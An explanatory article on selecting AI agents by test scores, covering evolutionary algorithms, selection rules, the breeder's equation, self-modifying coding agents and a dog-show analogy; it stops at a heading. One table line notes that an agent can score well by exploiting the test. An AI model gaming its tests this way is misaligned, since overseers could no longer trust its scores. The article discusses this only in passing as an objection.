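# Breeding artificial agents by test score: selection with a fixed, external judge

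## What it means to breed artificial agents

Breeding artificial agents means producing capable programs by selecting them on test scores. A population of agents takes a test, the best scorers become parents, and their altered copies take the test in turn. An agent is any program that acts on a task, such as one that steers a robot or repairs software. An external judge, a scoring procedure outside the agents, scores their results without access to their internal states. Computer scientists have worked on versions of this for more than half a century, and since 2025 several research groups have applied it to agents that run on large language models.

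A member who posts as Paul_Lamb described the idea plainly in *Self-improving intelligence*, a thread active in March 2019 on the forum of Numenta, a company that bases its AI research on theories of the neocortex. Lamb wanted to start from a "seed" organism, a program with the basic parts it would need to control a body, model itself and its world, and learn to satisfy its needs. Each generation would face varied challenges, and a judge algorithm would pick the parents of the next generation by their scores. The judge would consider only performance, not how the programs work internally. Lamb added that it would not have to be intelligent, because it only follows a simple set of rules.

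The challenges would cover the seven kinds of intelligence that the psychologist Howard Gardner proposed, and a creature's score would combine all seven. Lamb knew that mainstream psychologists have widely criticised Gardner's theory but used it as a source of ideas for tests. A musical challenge might play a song and measure how quickly and accurately the creature could mimic it. Every creature would receive sensory input and send commands through one standard interface. The judge would check that interface first, and a creature that had broken it could never become a parent.

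The plan goes further than ordinary breeding in two ways. The creatures were to rewrite their own source code, so to be selected, a parent would have to produce offspring more intelligent than itself, not just score well. Lamb also meant to write new challenges as the generations improved, so the test would grow while the judge's rules stayed the same. Lamb wanted to find out how little intelligence a program needs before it can write better versions of itself, and doubted that the threshold is the human level.

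Another member asked why the process should start from a seed, when evolution could in principle begin from nothing. Lamb answered that creatures without some key features of intelligence would be too hard to tell apart. The breeder would wait a long time for several properties to arise together by chance before seeing any improvement. All of this was a plan, and Lamb said a great many pieces were still missing.

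### One generation by hand

Computer scientists know the procedure underneath as an evolutionary algorithm. Eiben and Smith's textbook chapter *What is an Evolutionary Algorithm?* sets it out in a few lines of pseudocode, which come to this:

1. Make an initial population, usually at random.
2. Test every agent and turn its results into a score.
3. Select parents, with a preference for high scores.
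4. Copy the parents with changes. Mutation alters one parent's description; recombination mixes the descriptions of two.
5. Test the children, decide which agents stay and which ones the children replace, and go back to step 3.

The loop ends when some agent is good enough or the computing budget runs out.

The population is the set of agents, alive or stored, that are available as parents at a given time. A genotype is the heritable description of an agent, which step 4 copies and alters. The phenotype is what the agent built from that description does when it runs. The fitness function is the rule that turns test results into the score used for selection. In the textbook chapter's small example, the task is to find a whole number with a large square. The number 18 is a phenotype, its binary code 10010 is the genotype, and its fitness is 18², or 324.

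An example closer to an agent is a set of six programs that each steer a simulated cleaning robot. Each program's genotype is six bits, and each bit switches one behavior on or off, such as following the left wall or backing up after a bump. The phenotype is how the robot drives. The test has 20 rooms, and the fitness function gives one point for each room that ends up clean. The scores in this example are invented.

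| Agent | Genotype | Rooms cleaned | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 101100 | 12 | parent, stays |
| B | 001110 | 7 | goes |
| C | 110010 | 9 | goes |
| D | 110101 | 14 | parent, stays |
| E | 010001 | 4 | goes |
| F | 011011 | 8 | goes |

The population averages 9 rooms. Suppose the top two agents stay and become parents, and their four children replace the other four agents.

| Child | Genotype | Origin | Rooms cleaned |
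|---|---|---|---|
| G | 110001 | D with the fourth bit flipped | 16 |
| H | 010101 | D with the first bit flipped | 11 |
| I | 101110 | A with the fifth bit flipped | 3 |
| J | 101101 | first half of A, second half of D | 13 |

The new population (A, D, G, H, I and J) averages 11.5, and the best score has risen from 14 to 16. Only G beats both parents, and a single flipped bit ruined I's score. The four children average 10.75, which is below their parents' average of 13 but above the previous population's 9. Over a few hundred generations, small gains like this can add up if they continue.

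Step 3 used only the column of scores, so selection would work the same way if the agents were described by something other than bits. The textbook chapter explains that, in general, the mutation and recombination operators have to match the genotype, while selection depends only on fitness. Keeping A and D ensures that the best score in the population never falls, provided the same agent always gets the same score. Some versions of the loop discard all the parents every time and lose that guarantee.

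### What a genotype can be

The early schools of the field differed largely in the kind of description they bred. Eiben and Schoenauer, in *Evolutionary Computing*, trace the idea of breeding to the 1950s and three separate inventions of it to the 1960s. John Holland's genetic algorithms in the United States came to use strings of bits. The evolution strategies of Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel in Germany used lists of real numbers, and Lawrence Fogel's evolutionary programming used simple state machines. A fourth school, genetic programming, emerged in the early 1990s and bred computer programs in the form of trees.

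In *Computational Evolution*, Humphrys gives a neural network as the standard illustration of this scheme. The genotype is the list of weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection, and the phenotype is the network with those weights. Past work of this kind stopped at a few million weights, which long seemed a hard limit. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) then applied an evolution strategy to all the weights of language models that have billions, using only 30 altered copies per round.

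Program code can also be the genotype, but the program that evolves isn't always the agent itself. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), language models propose algorithms and automated evaluators score them. This improves the algorithms, so the survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) classes it as solving a task rather than changing the agent that solves it. Lamb's creatures were meant to rewrite themselves, and the coding agents in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) do so too, although their language model stays fixed.

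That last arrangement is now common. Its genotype is the scaffold (much of the literature says "harness"), which is the prompts, tools and control code that turn a language model into an agent. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, write an agent as a pair, *A* = (*M*, *H*), where *M* is a frozen model and *H* is the scaffold. Children inherit *M* unchanged and *H* with changes. The experimenter decides how much of *H* may change. Wang and colleagues ran one agent whose inner source code could be edited and another that allowed changes only to its outer layer of prompts, skills, configuration and external orchestration. In both cases much of what the agent can do comes from *M*, which no child can alter and which has no real equivalent in dog breeding.

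The fitness function for such agents is usually simple. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) writes the score of an agent *h* as the plain average over a finite set of tasks *T*:

$$y(h) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{\tau \in T} s_\tau(h)$$

Here $s_\tau(h)$ is the agent's score on task τ, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. An agent that solves 30 tasks out of 60 gets 0.5, no matter which 30 they are.

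### Breeders, nature and gradients

Breeding artificial agents by test score is closer to breeding horses than to Darwin's natural selection, despite the textbook vocabulary of fitness and survival. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) distinguish artificial from natural selection in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. In artificial selection, the breeder chooses parents by a stated criterion. A horse breeder mates the fastest animals, and a researcher who wants a walking robot breeds the controllers that travel farthest before falling. Natural selection has no stated criterion and no target. Digital organisms compete for something scarce, such as the processor time they need to copy themselves, and the ones that survive and reproduce are the parents.

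Humphrys illustrates how far survival can differ from selection by score. In the example, creatures in a simulated world get energy from food, use energy with every action, and die if they use too much. A successful creature in that world might do nothing and survive because it uses no energy, but no breeder selecting by score would have chosen it.

Lamb's plan was mostly selective breeding, with some natural selection, because a child program that crashed would be eliminated before any judge could score it. When another member of the *Self-improving intelligence* thread compared the project to the evolution of apple trees, Lamb preferred to compare it to the selective breeding of genetically modified organisms. Lamb hoped that the programs' changes to their own code would start as accidents and become more deliberate.

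Biologists use artificial selection in the same hands-off way. *Artificial selection improves pollutant degradation by bacterial communities* contrasts two ways to assemble a useful mix of microbes. Researchers can study each candidate species and use that knowledge to combine them, or they can select whole communities by how well they perform while staying "blind to the properties of each species".

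Most modern AI systems are made by gradient training rather than by either kind of selection. *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution* explains that a procedure called backpropagation calculates the gradient of an objective with respect to each parameter of the model. The gradient shows which way a small change to each weight would move the result and by how much, and the training program then adjusts all the weights at once. Breeding has no such information. As Humphrys puts it, the search measures the height of the points it tries but never the slope, so it gives no indication of which direction to move the genes.

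The method of Qiu and colleagues sits awkwardly between the two. Each round makes *N* copies of the model, adds random noise $\varepsilon_n$ to the weights of each copy, and scores the copies. It then moves the original weights θ by an average of the noise, with the score $R_n$ of each copy as its weight:

$$\theta_{t} = \theta_{t-1} + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} R_n\,\varepsilon_n$$

The constant α sets the size of the step. In practice the researchers first rescale the scores to an average of zero, so copies that did worse than average push the weights away from their noise. Only scores enter the formula, as in breeding. But every copy contributes in proportion to its score, whereas a breeder would pick parents, and the method changes one model in small steps instead of maintaining a population. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, the method took a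 Qwen model with 3 billion weights from 10.0% to 60.5% correct. The best reinforcement learning run in the researchers' comparison reached 32.5%.

Breeding needs only a score, so it can be used when there is no slope to follow, which is often the case. Nobody can differentiate "tests passed" with respect to a line of Python or a sentence in a prompt. Breeding can also be used when a slope exists but fits the goal badly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) used an evolution strategy to try to train a model's answers to agree with its separate reports about what it knows. The strategy scored whole models, because ordinary example-by-example training is poorly suited to a goal that concerns the relation between two outputs. Breeding requires a great deal of testing, and Eiben and Schoenauer estimate that fitness evaluation takes up 99% of the computation in most real-world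 problems.

### Coding agents, the busiest current use

Software repair suits this method because the tests already exist, and evolving coding agents has become its most active use. Zhou and colleagues catalogue 108 methods for coding agents that improve themselves: two from 2023, six from 2024, 25 from 2025 and 75 from part of 2026. Not all of these involve breeding, since some keep a single agent and add to its memory or retrain its model, but the upward trend is still clear.

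Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026) apply the old loop to coding agents in *The View from Nowhere*. They start with one agent and run ten generations with two children in each. A language model chooses each mutation, instead of leaving it to chance. It studies a task from the parent's record, compares how other agents in the population handled it, and proposes one change to the scaffold, which the parent then makes in a copy of itself. For one task from the Django web framework, 10 of the 17 attempts on record had ended with an empty patch, meaning no repair. The model found that an agent could finish without checking whether it had produced anything. The child got that check and a limited number of tries at fixing an empty result.

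Each child is first tested on 10 tasks, and only if it does well enough is it tested on another 50. After the last generation, the agent with the highest score over the 60 tasks wins. That score alone decides the winner, although the language model that proposes changes reads source code and execution logs at length. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues, winners solved 72.1% of 200 tasks, but those 200 included the 60 used to guide the search.

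## How scores decide which agents become parents

Once the agents have scores, the breeder can make the top scorer the only parent or just give it a better chance of being picked. That choice affects how fast the population improves and how soon it runs out of variety. *The Nature of Selection* (Price, 1995) defines selection broadly enough to cover every option. Selection happens when the amount that each member passes on depends, other than by chance, on some property of that member. Here the amount is the number of children and the property is the test score, so picking parents at random is not selection.

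### The main rules on one table

The six cleaning robots from the first section scored 14, 12, 9, 8, 7 and 4. Most rules draw parents one at a time and can draw a good agent several times. *N* is the number of agents.

Score-proportional selection gives agent *i*, with score $f_i$, the chance

$$p_i = \frac{f_i}{\sum_j f_j}$$

Programmers picture this as a roulette wheel on which each agent has a slot sized in proportion to its score. Robot D has 14 of the 54 points, so it is picked in about 26% of the draws.

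Rank-based selection sorts the agents from worst (rank 1) to best (rank *N*) and then ignores the scores. Motoki, in *Calculating the Expected Loss of Diversity of Selection Schemes*, writes the common linear version as

$$p_k = \frac{1}{N}\left(\eta + (2-2\eta)\,\frac{k-1}{N-1}\right)$$

where *k* is the agent's rank and η, between 0 and 1, is how often the worst agent can expect to win in *N* draws. At η = 0 the worst agent never becomes a parent. At η = 1 everyone has the same chance.

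Tournament selection draws *t* agents at random and keeps the best of them. The agent of rank *k* wins if all *t* contestants have rank *k* or lower but do not all have rank *k* − 1 or lower, which gives

$$p_k = \frac{k^t-(k-1)^t}{N^t}$$

Truncation selection, the usual rule in livestock breeding, keeps the top-scoring fraction *T* of the *N* agents. Each time a parent is chosen, these agents all have the same chance, 1/(*TN*), of being picked, and the rest have none.

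| Robot | Score | Proportional | Rank-based, η = 0 | Two-way tournament | Truncation, top third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 14 | 26% | 33% | 31% | 50% |
| A | 12 | 22% | 27% | 25% | 50% |
| C | 9 | 17% | 20% | 19% | 0 |
| F | 8 | 15% | 13% | 14% | 0 |
| B | 7 | 13% | 7% | 8% | 0 |
| E | 4 | 7% | 0 | 3% | 0 |

The rank-based and tournament columns are close because linear ranking and two-way tournaments have the same expected effect, as Goldberg and Deb proved in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*. The small gap comes from tournaments in which a robot meets itself, and it disappears if the two contestants must be different robots.

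Evolution strategies apply selection later, when parents and children compete for places. In their notation, μ is the number of parents and λ the number of children. A "plus" scheme, (μ + λ), pools parents and children and keeps the best μ. A "comma" scheme, (μ, λ), discards all the parents and keeps the best μ children. In the robot example, D and A had children that scored 16, 13, 11 and 3. The (2 + 4) scheme picks the child that scored 16 and D, which scored 14, as the next parents. The (2, 4) scheme picks the children that scored 16 and 13, so it discards D in favor of a lower-scoring robot.

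The comma scheme discards all parents after each generation, even those that scored higher than their offspring. This makes it safer when scores contain luck, because a parent can't survive on one lucky score. *An Empirical Comparison of Selection Methods in Evolutionary Algorithms* found that schemes that replace the whole generation were "remarkably immune to evaluation noise" and that schemes that retain parents were much less so.

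### One extreme score, and five equal ones

Suppose the test now counts rooms cleaned before the battery runs out, and D cleans 140 while the others score as before. Under proportional selection, D's chance rises from 26% to 78%, and no other robot has more than 7%. Eiben and Schoenauer warn that even a carefully chosen scale won't stop such a "super-individual" from quickly taking over. The other three columns of the table don't change, since D was already first. A plus scheme would keep D as a parent until two other robots beat 140, while a comma scheme would drop it after one round.

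Adding 100 points to every robot's score on the original test produces the opposite distortion. Under proportional selection, D's chance falls to 17.4% and E's rises to 15.9%, so scores barely affect which robots are selected, even though the robots and the gaps between their scores haven't changed.

Ties cause more trouble for all the rules. If the judge rounds each score to the nearest ten, E gets 0 and the other five all get 10, so D no longer has an advantage over B, which cleaned half as many rooms. If the program breaks ties at random, each of the five has a 19% or 20% chance under every rule in the table, so the choice of rule hardly matters. If it breaks ties by position in the list, some robots gain an advantage unrelated to cleaning. A plus scheme also needs a policy for a child that only equals its parent. The simplest plus scheme, with one parent and one child, usually accepts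 the child, which lets the search move among agents with equal scores.

### What order keeps and what it discards

Three of the four rules in the table, along with the plus and comma schemes, use only the order of the scores, so nobody has to decide whether a score of 80 is twice as good as 40 or whether the zero point means anything. Goldberg and Deb add that ranking keeps selection pressure steady throughout the run. Under proportional selection, the pressure depends on the distribution of scores across the whole population and weakens as the scores bunch together.

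Proportional selection can fail badly, mostly because of how the scores are scaled. OneMax, the field's standard easy problem, scores a string of *n* bits by counting its 1s. *First Steps Towards a Runtime Comparison of Natural and Artificial Evolution* (Paixão, Sudholt and colleagues, 2015) cites earlier work showing that a simple genetic algorithm with proportional selection almost certainly fails on OneMax, even given exponential time. *Theoretical Analysis of Fitness-Proportional Selection* showed that a simple rescaling of the scores makes such an algorithm succeed on a wide range of problems.

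Order does throw information away. A child that beats its parent by one task counts the same as a child that beats it by thirty. Paixão and colleagues studied a case where this matters, using a model from population genetics in which a single current genotype meets one mutant at a time. The mutant takes over with a probability that depends on the difference in score, Δ*f*:

$$p = \frac{1-e^{-s}}{1-e^{-Ns}}, \qquad s = 2\beta\,\Delta f$$

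Here *N* is the size of the underlying population and β is the strength of selection. The process nearly always accepts large improvements, often rejects small ones, and sometimes accepts a slightly worse mutant. On a test function called Balance, it follows the steepest slope and almost certainly finds the optimum in polynomial time. The one-parent, one-child scheme, which uses only the ranking of scores, needs exponential time on average.

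But the same analysis shows that the process is sensitive to its settings. On OneMax, it is efficient when *Nβ* is at least ½ ln(11*n*), but takes exponential time when *Nβ* is a constant factor below ½ ln *n*. An experimenter who knows the right scale can use the sizes of the score differences. With a new benchmark, nobody knows the right scale, so selecting by the order of the scores is the sensible default.

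### Selection intensity

Breeders compare selection rules by the selection differential *S*, which is the mean score of the selected parents minus the mean score of the whole population. For the six robots, with each parent counted once each time it is selected, *S* is 1.2 points under proportional selection, 1.8 with two-way tournaments, 2.2 with linear ranking and 4 when only D and A are parents.

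A differential of 4 points means little until one knows how much the scores vary. Selection intensity therefore divides by the standard deviation σ of the population's scores:

$$i = \frac{S}{\sigma}$$

Much stricter selection can produce a smaller selection differential when the population varies less. In an example from *Short-Term Selection Response* (Walsh, 2020), keeping the top half of a population with a standard deviation of 2 yields a differential of 1.6, while keeping the top fifth of a population with a standard deviation of 1 yields only 1.4.

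If scores follow a bell curve, the fraction of agents kept determines the selection intensity in advance. When truncation keeps a fraction *p*, the intensity is $i = \varphi(z)/p$, where *z* is the cutoff in standard deviations from the mean and φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*.

| Fraction kept | 50% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection intensity | 0.80 | 1.40 | 1.76 | 2.06 | 2.67 | 2.89 |

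Selection intensity rises more slowly as the breeder rejects more candidates for each parent kept. Raising it from 2.06 to 2.89 requires rejecting ten times as many.

The selection intensity of a *t*-way tournament is the expected highest value among *t* random draws from a standard bell curve. Cantú-Paz's *Selection Intensity in Genetic Algorithms with Generation Gaps* gives 0.5642 for two-way tournaments. The intensity for the robots is also 0.56, partly by luck because there are so few of them.

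Proportional selection has no fixed intensity, and a short derivation shows why. The textbook chapter *Short-term Changes in the Mean* gives a general identity, due to Robertson and Price, by which *S* equals the covariance between an agent's score and its relative number of children. Under proportional selection the relative number of children is the score divided by the mean, $f/\bar f$. So

$$S = \mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\frac{f}{\bar f},\, f\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{\bar f}, \qquad i = \frac{\sigma}{\bar f}$$

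As a population improves, its mean score rises and its scores usually draw together. When an agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score, both changes reduce the advantage of higher-scoring agents, just when the remaining improvements are hardest to find.

Removing agents is also a form of selection, even when parents are chosen at random. Some algorithms replace one agent at a time and always delete the worst one. Cantú-Paz calculated a selection intensity of 2.96 for this method in a population of 256 with randomly chosen parents, which is higher than a breeder gets by keeping only the top 1%.

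### The breeder's equation

The selection differential describes the parents, but the breeder cares about the next generation. The children of exceptional parents are usually less exceptional than their parents, and the breeder's equation predicts by how much.

Plot each child's score against the average score of its parents, and suppose the points scatter around a straight line:

$$z_{\text{child}} = \mu + b\,(z_{\text{parents}} - \mu) + e$$

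Here μ is the population mean, *b* is the slope, and *e* is a deviation that averages zero. Now average both sides over the selected parents. The average of $z_{\text{parents}} - \mu$ is the selection differential *S*. The average of $z_{\text{child}} - \mu$ is the change in the mean from one generation to the next, which breeders call the response, *R*. So *R* = *bS*. The slope *b* is the heritability, the share of the parents' advantage that their offspring inherit on average, and its usual symbol is $h^2$:

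$$R = h^2 S = h^2\, i\,\sigma$$

In an imaginary population of agents, scores average 40 points with a standard deviation of 10. The breeder keeps the top 20%, so *i* is 1.40, *S* is 14 points, and the parents average 54. If the heritability is 0.3, the expected gain is 0.3 × 14 = 4.2 points, and the children average 44.2. The other 9.8 points of the parents' lead came from things they couldn't pass on, such as luck on the test. Keeping only the top 5% would raise the gain to 6.2 points.

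There is no gain if either the selection differential or heritability is zero. If every agent scores 40, σ is zero and so is the differential, however strict the selection. If scores vary but heritability is zero, there can be, in Walsh's words, "lots of selection but no response". The parents still average 54, but their children average 40 again.

The equation can also be rearranged to estimate heritability from the results of selection. The children of D and A averaged 10.75 rooms against a population mean of 9, so *R* was 1.75. The parents averaged 13, so *S* was 4, and the realized heritability *R*/*S* was 0.44. This calculation ignores that D had more offspring than A. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* recommends weighting each parent by its number of offspring, which raises *S* to 4.25 and lowers the estimate to 0.41. The correction is much larger in the chapter's own example, where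 the best of five parents has one offspring, the two weakest have five each, and the unweighted figure overstates the expected response by half.

### From livestock to bit strings

Heinz Mühlenbein and Dirk Schlierkamp-Voosen used this equation in their breeder genetic algorithm. They noted that "there is no genetics involved in this equation." They described the algorithm's theory in a paper in *Genetic Algorithms within the Framework of Evolutionary Computation*, workshop proceedings edited by Hopf (1994). They thought efficient evolutionary algorithms should be based on the science of breeding rather than on natural selection, because a breeder can state and predict what selection will do. Their algorithm uses truncation, normally with the top 10% to 50% as parents, and tracks *R*/*S* as it runs.

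OneMax shows the method at its best. Let *p* be the share of 1s in the population. The mean score is then *np*, and if the bits vary independently the standard deviation is $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. Each bit adds to the score on its own, and recombination passes the parents' average on intact, so heritability is 1. The breeder's equation becomes

$$R = i\,\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}$$

Summing these gains over generations shows that a random population needs about $\frac{\pi}{2}\sqrt{n}/i$ generations to turn every bit into a 1, or about 16 generations for 64 bits and an intensity of 0.8. For proportional selection, the same theory gives a response of only 1 − *p*, less than one bit per generation, and the population needs about 222 generations to get 63 of the 64 bits right.

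Mühlenbein and Schlierkamp-Voosen checked the theory in simulations that began with only one bit in 64 set to 1. After a small correction to the standard deviation, the prediction fitted a population of 1,024 very well. Populations of 256 and 64 never reached the optimum. With 64 random agents, about 37% of the bit positions would hold no 1 in any agent at the start, and recombination can't create one, so the failure of the smallest population is unsurprising.

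They then measured heritability on problems where bits interact, using the slope of children's scores on parents' scores. One problem split the string into groups of three bits and gave points only for groups that were all 1s. Without selection, the slope was about 0.7. With groups of five it fell to about 0.4, because a child that inherits only four of the five 1s in a group gets no points for that group. The last problem was deceptive: following higher scores leads away from the best solution. Once selection began, heritability on this problem became erratic, and half the time it was negative, meaning that higher-scoring parents tended to have lower-scoring children.

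### Where the equation breaks for programs

An evolving program resembles the interacting problems more than OneMax, because whether a line of code helps or hurts depends on the lines around it. This dependence lowers heritability, but low heritability doesn't invalidate the equation, which fails seriously only when its assumptions don't hold.

*Short-term Changes in the Mean* lists one of these as a technical restriction, that the population mean must not change when there is no selection. This is roughly true in livestock, but random edits to working programs mostly do nothing or break something, so the mean of unselected children drops. If the edits lower children's scores by 5 points on average in the example above, the predicted gain of 4.2 points becomes a loss of 0.8, even though selection works exactly as before.

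Current coding agents can violate the same assumption in the opposite direction. In Yan and colleagues' system, a language model studies the record of failures before it proposes a change. If its proposals are good, children will outscore even randomly chosen parents, and the population will improve without selection. An experimenter who divides *R* by *S* would attribute the proposer's contribution to inheritance. Applying the same mutations to randomly chosen parents would separate the two effects, and seems the obvious control for any claim that selection causes the improvement.

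Another assumption is that the relation between parents' and children's scores is a straight line. If it is curved, the parents' mean no longer determines the children's mean. Two parents who score 40 and 60 can have children with a quite different average score from the children of two parents who score 50 each. The relation would curve if a top score depended on a delicate combination of settings, because almost any change to the combination would lower the score.

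Most coding agents are also copies of a single parent with a few edits, so they resemble plant clones more than cattle. A clone inherits its parent's whole genotype, including the combinations that sexual reproduction breaks up, so the relevant quantity is the broad-sense heritability $H^2$, which is at least as large as $h^2$. The first generation of selection therefore works well. Later generations gain less, because selection among clones quickly uses up the existing differences and only mutation supplies new ones. The breeder's equation is most reliable for one generation of selection from an unselected population, and much less reliable after many generations.

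### Takeover and the loss of diversity

Selection depends on variation among agents and also reduces it. Takeover time, one of two standard measures of how fast this happens, is the number of generations it takes for the best agent's copies to fill the population through selection alone, without mutation or recombination.

Let *Q* be the share of the population that is not a copy of the best agent. A tournament of size *t* selects a non-copy only if all *t* contestants are non-copies, so the share after one generation is $Q^t$. With six robots and two-way tournaments, *Q* starts at 5/6 and is squared each round. The expected share of D, the best robot, starts at 17% and rises to 31%, 52%, 77%, 95%, and then above 99% after five rounds.

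Goldberg and Deb worked out takeover times for all the common rules. Their formulas give these values for a population of 256:

| Rule | Takeover time in generations |
|---|---|
| Proportional, scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 | about 1,420 |
| Two-way tournament | 10.5 |
| Four-way tournament | 5.2 |
| Sixteen-way tournament | 2.6 |
| One at a time, strong ranking, worst agent deleted | 2.8 |

A real search doesn't find the best possible agent in ten generations, because that agent isn't in the starting population. The times are rough estimates of how long recombination can keep producing new kinds of agents before all novelty has to come from mutation.

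Loss of diversity is the share of agents that never become parents in a single round. Motoki calculated it from the chances given earlier. In a large population, an agent with chance $p_k$ on each of *N* draws is never picked with probability $(1-p_k)^N$, and the average over all agents is the expected loss. Blickle and Thiele had earlier estimated the loss for two-way tournaments at 25%, but they overlooked good agents that miss out by bad luck. The correct figure is 43%. The table lists these losses beside the selection intensities.

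| Rule | Selection intensity | Agents that never become parents |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 0 | 37% |
| Two-way tournament | 0.56 | 43% |
| Three-way tournament | 0.85 | 50% |
| Truncation, top 50% | 0.80 | 57% |
| Truncation, top 20% | 1.40 | 80% |
| Ten-way tournament | 1.54 | 73% |
| Truncation, top 5% | 2.06 | 95% |

Even choosing parents at random leaves out more than a third of the population, with no gain in scores. Mühlenbein and Schlierkamp-Voosen found that this drift alone makes a population uniform. For a single gene with two versions that start in equal numbers, this takes about 1.4*N* generations in a population of *N* agents, or 140 for 100 agents. The same drift occurs when all agents tie on the test, so the population loses variety while its scores stay the same.

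The table also shows that rules of similar strength can leave different numbers of agents without offspring. Ten-way tournaments select harder than truncation at 20% but leave more agents with offspring, because an agent just outside the top fifth sometimes wins. Part of truncation's loss at 50% is avoidable, because a breeder who gives each chosen parent the same number of children loses exactly half the agents. Cantú-Paz reports a rule of thumb that, among rules of equal intensity, the one that leaves the scores more varied is preferable.

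Strong selection speeds up convergence. On OneMax with 500 bits, the convergence formula gives 62 generations with two-way tournaments and 25 with truncation at 20%. But strong selection also makes flaws spread to the whole population. Goldberg and Deb describe how a harmful or useless gene can spread because it is in an otherwise excellent agent. In a coding agent, that could be a clumsy prompt inherited along with a very good testing tool. After takeover, every agent has the clumsy prompt, and the breeder has to wait for mutation to repair it. Researchers call this premature convergence, and Eiben and Schoenauer note that the experimenter then keeps testing a whole population without the advantages of having one.

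Larger populations help because they hold more alternatives and are less likely to lose good genes by chance. Mühlenbein and Schlierkamp-Voosen found in simulations that reaching the optimum takes a larger population when selection is very strong, and also when it is very weak, because drift then has time to eliminate good genes. An intermediate selection pressure minimizes the total number of tests, but Cantú-Paz left the theory for finding it to future work. The coding-agent run of Yan and colleagues had one founder and twenty children in total. Formulas that assume hundreds of agents are a rough guide at that size, where a single unlucky draw can end a promising line.

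## The dog-show argument: must a judge look inside?

The standard selection rules use only agents' scores, and the breeder's equation has no term for how an agent earned its score. Lamb defended this in *Self-improving intelligence* by comparing it to a dog show, where the judge "doesn't need to interpret the participants' neural activity". By this analogy, a judge of programs shouldn't need to know their internal states either.

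The argument has four premises, and each is open to a different objection.

| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| The breeder wants agents that perform in a certain way. | The breeder may also care how an agent would behave elsewhere, or what its descendants could become. |
| The tests measure that performance. | An agent can score well by exploiting the test, and a fixed test covers only some situations. |
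| Offspring inherit what made their parents perform well. | A top performer can be a poor parent, and a small change can break a good program. |
| Selection on results favors whatever mechanism produces them. | Selection favors nothing when all the agents get the same score. |

If all four premises hold, the judge doesn't need access to the mechanism, but looking inside could still take fewer resources or work better than testing.

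### What happens at a dog show

Real dog shows don't fit the argument well. At a conformation show, the judge assesses appearance by comparing each dog with the written standard for its breed, which covers things like proportions, coat and gait. Obedience and field trials test performance, and Lamb's challenges are much closer to those. The kind of contest matters because breeding dogs for one purpose doesn't make them suited to another. Hecht, Smaers and colleagues, in *Significant Neuroanatomical Variation Among Domestic Dog Breeds*, cite earlier research that found that working, show and pet dogs of the same breed differ significantly in behavior.

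The judge and the breeder are also different people. The judge ranks the dogs at the show. The breeder decides which dogs to mate, and can also use pedigrees, hip X-rays and genetic tests, some of which examine the dog's insides. Lamb's judge does both jobs, since its ranking decides which agents become parents. So showing that a show judge can ignore a dog's insides doesn't establish that a breeder can. The argument needs cases in which people bred only for what they could see and the insides changed to match.

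### Brains that no breeder examined

People reshaped dogs by selecting for looks and for work long before anyone could scan a brain or read a gene. *Canine Morphology* (Shearin and Ostrander, 2010) discusses how geneticists have since uncovered the molecular mechanisms behind some of the simpler traits.

In 2019, Hecht and colleagues examined whether this breeding had changed dogs' brains. They used MRI scans of 62 purebred dogs from 33 breeds, all patients at a veterinary hospital in Georgia whose brains looked normal. Software combined the scans into one average brain and measured how much each dog's brain differed from it at every point. A statistical method then identified six networks of brain regions whose sizes varied together from dog to dog.

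Each of the six networks correlated with at least one purpose the American Kennel Club gives for the breeds. A network involved in smell and taste was linked to scent hunting, and one involved in movement, eye movement and spatial navigation was linked to sight hunting. Most of the change occurred on the outermost branches of the dog family tree, within individual breeds, which suggests recent selection rather than distant ancestry. As far as the researchers knew, all the dogs were house pets, so a working life can't explain the differences.

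This is good evidence that selection on results can change a mechanism that nobody looked at. However, the sample was whichever dogs had come to the hospital, and Hecht and colleagues call the networks' functions an open question. Several networks also varied with skull shape, so breeding for head shape may explain part of the pattern.

Other scans show that head shape and brain layout are closely linked. *Human Induced Rotation and Reorganization of the Brain of Domestic Dogs* (Roberts, McGreevy and Valenzuela, 2010) compared 13 dogs with different skulls. The shorter the skull was for its width, the further the brain's long axis tilted downward (a correlation of 0.83) and the lower the olfactory lobe sat (0.81). Breeders who selected for a short face therefore also changed the brain's orientation. A judge who scores only the face cannot notice such side effects, and some pedigree breeds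 have acquired health problems in the same way.

A Russian experiment with silver foxes has a control group, which dog breeds lack. Since 1958, scientists have bred one strain to be tame, another to react to people with defensive aggression, and a third without selecting for behavior (Harvard Gazette, 2021). Brain research on these foxes also suggests an evolutionary change.

### Two reasons to chase a ball

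In Lamb's thread, another member objected that intelligence is harder to judge than looks. A dog that chases a ball may understand that its master wants the ball back, or it may just be excited. A judge who awards points for intelligence has to know which it is, and so "needs to get an appreciation of the dog's internal state".

Lamb answered that the creature needs access to its own internal state, because it must rate its models of the world by how well they help it meet its needs. The judge, however, only has to score the results. Lamb would program the lowest-level senses and motor commands by hand, and the models in between would organize themselves without anyone having to interpret them. The objector accepted this answer.

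The reply explains who needs the internal state, but not how the judge would tell the two dogs apart. The judge could run more tests, such as having the master throw the ball and walk away, or having a stranger run around without a ball. Sooner or later the two dogs would behave differently. Some test can reveal any internal difference that ever affects behavior, and a breeder who wants only performance has no reason to care about one that never does.

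A fixed test is the weak point in this answer, because someone has to think of the revealing case in advance. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GPT-3, a language model released in 2020. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but was wrong every time with three chickens, two ducks and four geese. A test that used only stationery would have missed this failure. GPT-4 got both right, but correct answers alone can't show whether it had one general method for adding or just more special cases.

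### One skull, two networks

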